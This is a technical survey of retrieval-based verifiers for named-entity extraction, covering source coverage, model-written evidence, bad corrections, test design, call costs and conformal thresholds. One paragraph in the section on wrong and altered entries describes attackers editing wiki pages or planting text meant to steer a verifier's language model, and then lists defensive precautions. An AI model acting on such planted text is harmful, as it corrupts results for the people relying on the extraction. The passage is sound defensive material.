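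Sending names to a person gives the best score, but the workload depends on coverage. At 90% coverage, the person reviews 24 names to find 16 errors, while at 36% they review 67 to find the same 16. The reviewer also needs information that the verifier lacked, such as the annotation guideline or knowledge of the field, because repeating the same search will find the same gap.

A second source can settle some names without human review. Saeed and Razniewski took a sample of subjects missing from Wikipedia, searched for them on selected websites, including 133 they had scored for quality, and found usable evidence for 71.8%. If that sample was representative, Wikipedia and these sites together would cover about 88% of all subjects.

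A second source can also help when the first has an entry that does not settle a claim. GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research conference, yielded ten claims. Wikipedia supported four and did not settle the other six. The selected websites supported five of those six.

Dropping names that are still missing from the source remains risky even with more coverage. At 88% coverage, the rule in the first version of the example would raise F1 only from 80 to 80.7, and the extra source will also have entries for some of the wrong predictions. The added entries help more when unfound names are kept. If they exposed four more errors in the example, F1 would rise from 81.6 to 83.3.

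### Entries written by a model

Qi and colleagues filled the gaps by having GPT-4o write a short description of every entity in the summaries. They checked 50 of these and judged 47 (94%) accurate, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%. The errors they report include describing the wrong sense of a name, inventing details about people and organisations, and giving facts from the wrong period.

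GPT-4o's written descriptions seemed to work much better than Wikidata. When Llama 3 8B judged summaries, its F1 was 0.464 with the descriptions and 0.388 with Wikidata. The paper, which again uses a different calculation, reports 0.313 for Wikidata. Most of the advantage probably came from having a description for every name.

But adding only the descriptions to the prompt barely changed F1, which went from 0.461 to 0.472 for GPT-4o and from 0.328 to 0.321 for Llama 3 8B. The higher scores came from a procedure that also compared each claim with the relevant part of the article and then searched for what was missing.

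This kind of evidence is circular for a verifier. If GPT-4o wrongly believes that a receptor is a lipid, it will probably write an entry that says so and then use the entry to confirm the label. It may also write a convincing description of a company that does not exist. The 94% does not measure that risk, because the researchers built FHSumBench from correct summaries, which mostly name real things. VerifiNER also did badly when GPT-3.5 wrote its evidence from memory.

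Sun and colleagues ran into a related problem when their system had to choose the best of five attempts, some successful and some not, at each of 36 tasks. It chose a successful attempt for 30 tasks. In two of the six failures, it approved an unsuccessful attempt because its checks relied on the state the agent itself had left the computer in.

A description from a stronger model can still give a weaker one information that it lacks, and such descriptions are becoming more accurate. In automated checks of 1,000 facts each, 75.5% of GPT-4.1's facts in GPTKB v1.5 were true, compared with 92.8% of GPT-5.1's in GPTKB 2.0. The two knowledge bases were also built differently, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. A careful system would store model-written entries separately and not use them to overrule a prediction without outside support.

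### Wrong, outdated and altered entries

An entry about a namesake is especially likely to mislead when the right entity has no entry. Suppose a review mentions *Munich*, Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, and the source has an entry only for the city. The extractor correctly labels the name as a creative work, but the verifier finds the city and changes the label to location. The verifier should have reported "nothing found" instead of treating the label as "contradicted". The earlier linking errors with "Hamlet" were easier to fix because Wikidata had an entry for the play.

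GPTKB 2.0 reduces such confusion by storing a short description with every name. When a new fact mentions "Munich", a model compares the context with the descriptions of existing entries and can reject them all. In a hand check of 100 merges of mentions with the same name, 98 were correct.

Embedding search can also return an accurate entry for a related but different thing. If a source has no entry for the protein "retinoic acid receptor", the search may return the entry for "retinoic acid", a small molecule.

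An entry can also be true now but false when the document was written. One of GPT-4o's descriptions called Donald Trump the 45th president of the United States, although the text dated from 2016, before he took office. This error could affect a specific type such as "politician" or "head of state", though not the label "person". For older texts, a verifier needs entries that include dates, or a copy of the source from the same period.

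Some errors in a source may be deliberate. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia and Wikidata pages, and anyone can publish a website. Someone who wants a verifier to accept a false name or reject a true one could alter a page it is likely to retrieve, or add text meant to steer the language model. Volunteers usually reverse obvious vandalism quickly, but a small, plausible change can last longer.

Several precautions reduce the risk without removing it. A verifier can use a dated copy of the source instead of live pages, and prefer databases with professional editors. It can also require independent sources to agree before it changes a prediction, since agreement between websites that copied the fact from each other is weak evidence. If it stores the exact text it retrieved, a person can later trace a bad correction to its cause.

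### Right answers made wrong

A model can introduce an error by misreading even an accurate entry. *When Evidence Shapes Collaboration* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a system that answers difficult science questions using retrieved text. The question was how fast a particle's spin precesses, or wobbles, after a magnetic field changes direction. One model correctly answered that the frequency stays the same, because it depends on the field's strength. A second model, acting as verifier, misread an ambiguous passage about field direction and divided the answer by the square root of two.

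In another case, the same verifier used retrieved text to correct a wrong answer about errors in genetic data. Overall, it raised accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions from 50.00% to 50.75%. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers it corrected or how many correct answers it made wrong, so this small gain could reflect a few corrections or many changes that mostly cancelled out.

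Nearly relevant evidence seems more harmful than irrelevant evidence. Jiang and colleagues found that retrieving more passages at random had little effect on accuracy, and Munnangi and colleagues saw a similar result with irrelevant definitions. A model can often ignore an unrelated passage, but an entry on "retinoic acid" is harder to ignore when the document mentions a retinoic acid receptor.

The number of bad corrections a verifier can make before F1 falls depends on the extractor's accuracy. Changing a correct prediction to a wrong one lowers F1 by as much as correcting a wrong one raises it, because the number of predictions stays the same. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct and the verifier fixes half of the 20 errors, it can spoil up to 10 correct predictions, or 12.5% of them, before F1 falls. If 95 are correct and it fixes half of the 5 errors, it can spoil only 2.6%. A verifier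 that helps a weak extractor can therefore harm a strong one, even if the verifier's error rate stays the same.

One safeguard is to require stronger evidence to change a prediction than to keep it. Sun and colleagues do this by accepting only conclusive refutations, but a model still has to interpret the evidence. In two of the 36 tasks, their system rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally.

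Their system also has a critic, a separate model that looks for cases in which correct work would fail the proposed check. Before each correction, an entity verifier could similarly check whether the original label could still be right even if the entry is accurate. This is true of "retinoic acid receptor", because the entry describes the molecule that binds to the receptor, so the verifier should leave the label unchanged.

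## Testing a verifier and counting its cost

A verifier that helps one extractor can harm another, so published scores are a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a verifier. To test one, a team needs a sample of its own documents with gold annotations. It should also save the extractor's predictions so that every version of the verifier checks the same ones.

### Counting what the verifier changes

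A verifier can correct or remove wrong predictions, but it can also alter or remove right ones. The table compares two invented verifiers on a text with 1,000 true entities. The extractor made 1,000 predictions, of which 900 were right, so precision, recall and F1 all started at 90%.

| Change | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong to removed | 30 | 30 |
| Right to wrong | 10 | 30 |
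| Right to removed | 10 | 60 |
| Share of errors corrected or removed | 70% | 70% |
| Precision afterwards | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| Recall afterwards | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| F1 afterwards | 93.9% | 89.0% |

Both verifiers deal with 70% of the errors, and both raise precision. But verifier B also damages 90 correct predictions, and its F1 falls by a point. The correction rate doesn't include this damage because it counts only predictions that were initially wrong.

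Kim and colleagues' correction rates for VerifiNER have this limitation. They are also averages over three extractors, which hides that VerifiNER lost more correct predictions than it gained with ConNER on GENIA. The breakdown by error type is more useful. On BC5CDR, VerifiNER corrected close to 90% of spurious mentions, which a simpler check that only deletes predictions might also do.

Small samples can mislead. If a verifier improves 12 predictions and damages 8, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if each change were equally likely to help or harm. Errors in the same document also tend to be related, so a tester should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents rather than single entities.

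Scores can differ between runs of the same model and prompt. Wang tested Gemma 4 on the same 214 Nepali tweets in two experiments, using the same prompt. Average F1 was 67.72 when the model processed only those tweets and 64.97 when they were part of the full test set, even though each tweet had its own call and the temperature was zero. Wang could not explain the gap, which is larger than many of the gains reported for verifiers. Each version should therefore be run several times under the same conditions.

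### The comparisons to run

A test needs several versions of the system to show what the retrieved evidence contributes.

| Version | What a comparison with the full verifier shows |
|---|---|
| No verifier | The total gain or loss |
| Self-verification with the same model and number of calls | Whether retrieval is a better use of the calls than more rechecking |
| Full procedure with retrieval switched off | What the lookup adds to this particular procedure |
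| Full procedure with irrelevant entries | Whether relevant facts matter, or only a longer prompt |
| Lookup used only to discard names without an entry | Whether reading the entry adds anything to knowing that it exists |

The self-verification baseline has to be strong enough for a fair comparison. If the full verifier makes 15 calls per entity, the self-check should also get 15, perhaps as repeated votes, and its prompt should include the same type definitions and worked examples. Switching off retrieval in the full verifier is not a substitute for this baseline, because the result can be worse than using no verifier, as it was in VerifiNER's ablation.

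Some systems, such as VerifiNER, discard candidates without an entry. Switching off retrieval may also remove that filter, so the last version in the table matters for these systems.

### Removing entries from the source

A test with one source measures the verifier at only one level of coverage. To measure the effect of gaps, a tester can remove entries until the source covers, for example, 75%, 50% and 25% of the true entities, and rerun the verifier at each level. The tester has to remove each entry's names and aliases too, or the search will still find the entry. The tester should also remove some entries for spurious mentions, since real sources are missing some of those too.

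Removing entries at random is the simplest method, but real sources mostly lack obscure entities, so another series that removes the least documented entries first will usually be closer to practice. The verifier is worth using until coverage falls to the point where F1 drops below the score without a verifier. In the earlier invented example, in which the verifier dropped every name it could not find, that point was 87% coverage.

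The source must not include test annotations, because they raise its coverage of the test documents but not of documents that arrive after deployment. If the source includes names from the training annotations, the team should test it with and without those names to separate the value of those annotations from that of the rest of the source.

### Calls, prices and time

Shlyk and colleagues estimate how many model calls each method needs to check a passage with n predicted entities. FETA's check needs one, and GPT-NER's needs n. VerifiNER needs between 2n and 2αn + 2n, where α is the number of tokens it adds to each side of a span. For ten entities and an α of 2, VerifiNER needs 20 to 60 calls.

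The estimate for VerifiNER is probably too low. The upper figure counts five calls per entity to assign types to candidates and one to choose between them. But VerifiNER repeats that choice and takes a vote, and the votes add up to ten in each of the three examples in its paper. Counting all ten gives 110 to 150 calls. There can also be more than five candidates. A two-token prediction has 15 when α is 2, although only those with an entry need a call. Voting is cheaper with some providers, which return several answers to one request and charge for the prompt only once.

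FETA's advantage is also smaller than it looks from the count, because Shlyk and colleagues split documents into sentences and treat each one as a passage, so a ten-sentence abstract can take ten calls. Their BC5CDR test set has about nine disease mentions per abstract, so for diseases alone FETA's check may need about as many calls as GPT-NER's. The problem remains in newer designs such as URA-NER, from September 2026, which validates each entity separately.

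Kim and colleagues spent $470 on GPT-3.5 for all their experiments. Their main results cover roughly 10,000 predictions, so the cost was below five cents per prediction, and probably well below, since the total also paid for the ablations and other tests. For another model, the cost of a call is

input tokens × price per input token + output tokens × price per output token.

Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A call that uses 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens then costs $0.003. These figures are illustrative, and a team should replace them with its provider's current prices and its own token counts.

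| Method | Calls for ten entities | Cost per passage | Cost for 100,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETA's check | 1 | $0.003 | $300 |
| GPT-NER's check | 10 | $0.03 | $3,000 |
| VerifiNER, one choice per entity | 20–60 | $0.06–0.18 | $6,000–18,000 |
| VerifiNER, ten votes per entity | 110–150 | $0.33–0.45 | $33,000–45,000 |

Models that reason before answering can cost far more, because providers usually charge for the reasoning as output.

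Dividing the cost by the net number of repairs gives a figure that a team can compare with what it pays a person to find and correct an error. Verifier A in the first table fixed or removed 70 errors and damaged 20 correct predictions, a net gain of 50. At 15 calls per entity, checking its 1,000 predictions would cost $45, or 90 cents per net repair.

Retrieving evidence from a local database usually takes milliseconds, but a web search can take a second or more, so searching for 50 candidates one after another could take close to a minute. Running the searches in parallel and storing the results for repeated names reduce the delay. VerifiNER's steps still have to run in order, because the model cannot choose between candidates before it has their types.

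The source also needs upkeep. UMLS, for example, has two releases a year. Someone has to install each one, check that the mapping from its types to the annotators' categories still works, and rerun the tests. For a small collection of documents, this work may cost more than the model calls.

### Checking only uncertain predictions

Selective verification reduces the number of calls by checking only the predictions that are likely to be wrong. If a system sends two of ten entities to VerifiNER, the estimate of 20 to 60 calls falls to between 4 and 12.

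The usual signal is the probability the model assigned to its own output. In tests on two sets of questions, *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that answers given without retrieval were less accurate when this probability was low. If an extractor reports its probabilities, getting this signal takes no extra computation.

Wang used this approach without retrieval. A small encoder labelled 2,299 tweets, and Gemma 4 relabelled the 214 in which the encoder gave any token a probability below 90%. F1 on the full set rose from 80.78 to 81.76. Gemma alone scored only 74.06, so relabelling only the selected tweets gave a better result with fewer calls. But the 81.76 relies on the higher of Gemma's two scores on the difficult tweets. With the lower one, the gain would probably have been under half a point.

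The main weakness is that errors made with high confidence never reach the verifier. The encoder's F1 was 63.23 on the difficult tweets and 87.02 on the others, which contained almost three quarters of the entities. If its precision and recall were similar, about half of its errors were in tweets that Gemma didn't check. A tester should therefore count the errors among the predictions that skip verification.

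*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) provides two useful controls for selective retrieval. One retrieves for the same number of items, chosen at random, to test whether the uncertainty signal is better than chance. The other uses the correct answers to decide when to retrieve, which is impossible in practice but shows the best possible result. The paper also counts retrievals and model calls separately. Its system makes one call to gauge confidence and a second if it retrieves, so it can search less often but make more calls than a system that always searches and answers once.

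*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a third outcome, in which the system abstains and leaves the case for a person. A model first judges from memory whether an answer is correct, and the system accepts the verdict if the model is confident enough. Otherwise the system searches the web and asks the model again, and it abstains if the model is still uncertain. With Qwen3-14B and a permitted error rate of 20%, about 45% of answers to one set of trivia questions needed no search. The researchers did not test the procedure on entities, but it would suit them, since a familiar name such as "retinoic acid" may need no lookup while a new drug does.

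### What conformal prediction guarantees

A confidence threshold of 90% does not mean that 90% of the accepted predictions are right. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the result meets a stated target.

Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, apply it to encoders. Their system returns a set of possible labelings for each sentence, where a labeling covers every word. In "Sarah is from New York City", one might mark "New York City" as a location and another might also mark "Sarah" as a person. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

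1. The researchers set aside labelled sentences that the model did not train on. For each, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct labeling.
2. They sort the scores. With 999 sentences and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
3. For a new sentence, the system returns every labeling whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct labeling with a probability of at least 95% if the new sentences and the labeled ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of texts. The guarantee applies to the set, not to any one labeling in it, and it holds on average, not for each kind of sentence. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the sets contained the correct labeling for only 92.3% of Russian sentences. Calibrating each language separately raised this to 96.1%, but the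 average Russian set grew from 1.9 labelings to 6.7. For sentences with four entities, the rate was 90.2%.

On a corrected version of CoNLL2003, the sets averaged between 4.6 and 25 labelings, depending on the model. A set of 25 is too large to use as a final answer, but a verifier could look up the alternatives in a short set, such as "New York" and "New York City".

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses a related method to decide which entities to accept and which to send to a person. It calculates confidence from the probabilities of an entity's tokens, which are unavailable for some leading models. On 100 radiology reports, with at most 10% of accepted entities allowed to be wrong, the method rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's entities and 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. The two models had similar F1 scores, but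 Llama's confidence scores separated right entities from wrong ones better.

Precision among the accepted entities was 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama, below the intended 90%. Shrestha and Kim chose the threshold at which the error rate on the labelled half of the data just met the target, leaving no margin for chance variation. Badshah and colleagues include a margin by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate to stay below the target.

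The right threshold also varies with the text. GPT-4.1 was overconfident on radiology reports and mostly underconfident on drug labels, where 97.7% of its entities were correct according to another model. Yet when Shrestha and Kim set a 5% limit for each label section separately, the method rejected every entity in the section on use in children.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a way to find out in advance whether a target is realistic. Let μ be the model's error rate and α the permitted one. In the best case, the system withholds only outputs that are completely wrong. Even then, it must withhold at least

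(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For a 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% on CoNLL2003 and a target of 10%, that is 15.6%. Applied to the radiology reports, the formula gives minimums of about 11% for GPT-4.1 and 6% for Llama. The much higher actual rejection rates show how poorly confidence identified the errors, especially for GPT-4.1.

Kotte also ran 16 tests that set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted outputs was still above the target. A team that uses such a threshold should therefore set it on the output of the complete system, including the verifier, and set it again when the documents, the model or the source changes.

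### A decision guide

What to try first depends on how common each type of error is. For entities other than identifiers, a verifier that retrieves evidence is worth its cost only if it outscores self-verification by more than the scores vary between runs.

| Most common error | What to try first | When to test retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented mentions | A string search | Not needed |
| Invented identifiers | A lookup in the database that issued them | Always |
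| Spurious mentions | A recheck in one pass, as in FETA | The names are too new or obscure for the model |
| Type errors | A recheck with type definitions and labelled examples | The errors concern facts, and the source covers most of the names |
| Span errors | Labelled examples that show where annotators set the boundaries | The source's names follow the same conventions |
| Omissions | An extractor that predicts more entities | The extra predictions need filtering |

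Coverage and the harm done by each kind of error determine what to do with names that the source lacks. If p is the probability that such a prediction is wrong, keeping it has an expected harm of p × the harm of a false entity. Dropping it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × the harm of a missed one. Dropping is therefore better when

p > harm of a missed entity / (harm of a missed entity + harm of a false entity).

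In the earlier example with 100 predictions, a name without an entry had a 67% chance of being wrong when the source covered 90% of true entities, and a 24% chance when it covered 36%.

| Relative harm | Drop if p is above | At 90% coverage | At 36% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed entity is four times as harmful | 80% | Keep | Keep |
| Both are equally harmful | 50% | Drop | Keep |
| A false entity is four times as harmful | 20% | Drop | Drop |

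A hospital searching its notes for possible drug reactions might be in the top row, since a doctor can dismiss a false alarm but will not see a reaction that the system dropped. A public database of drug names might be in the bottom row. Human review makes sense when it costs less than the expected harm of the better automatic choice. If either kind of error costs $10 and p is 67%, dropping the name has an expected cost of $3.30, so a reliable review is worthwhile if it costs less than $3.30.
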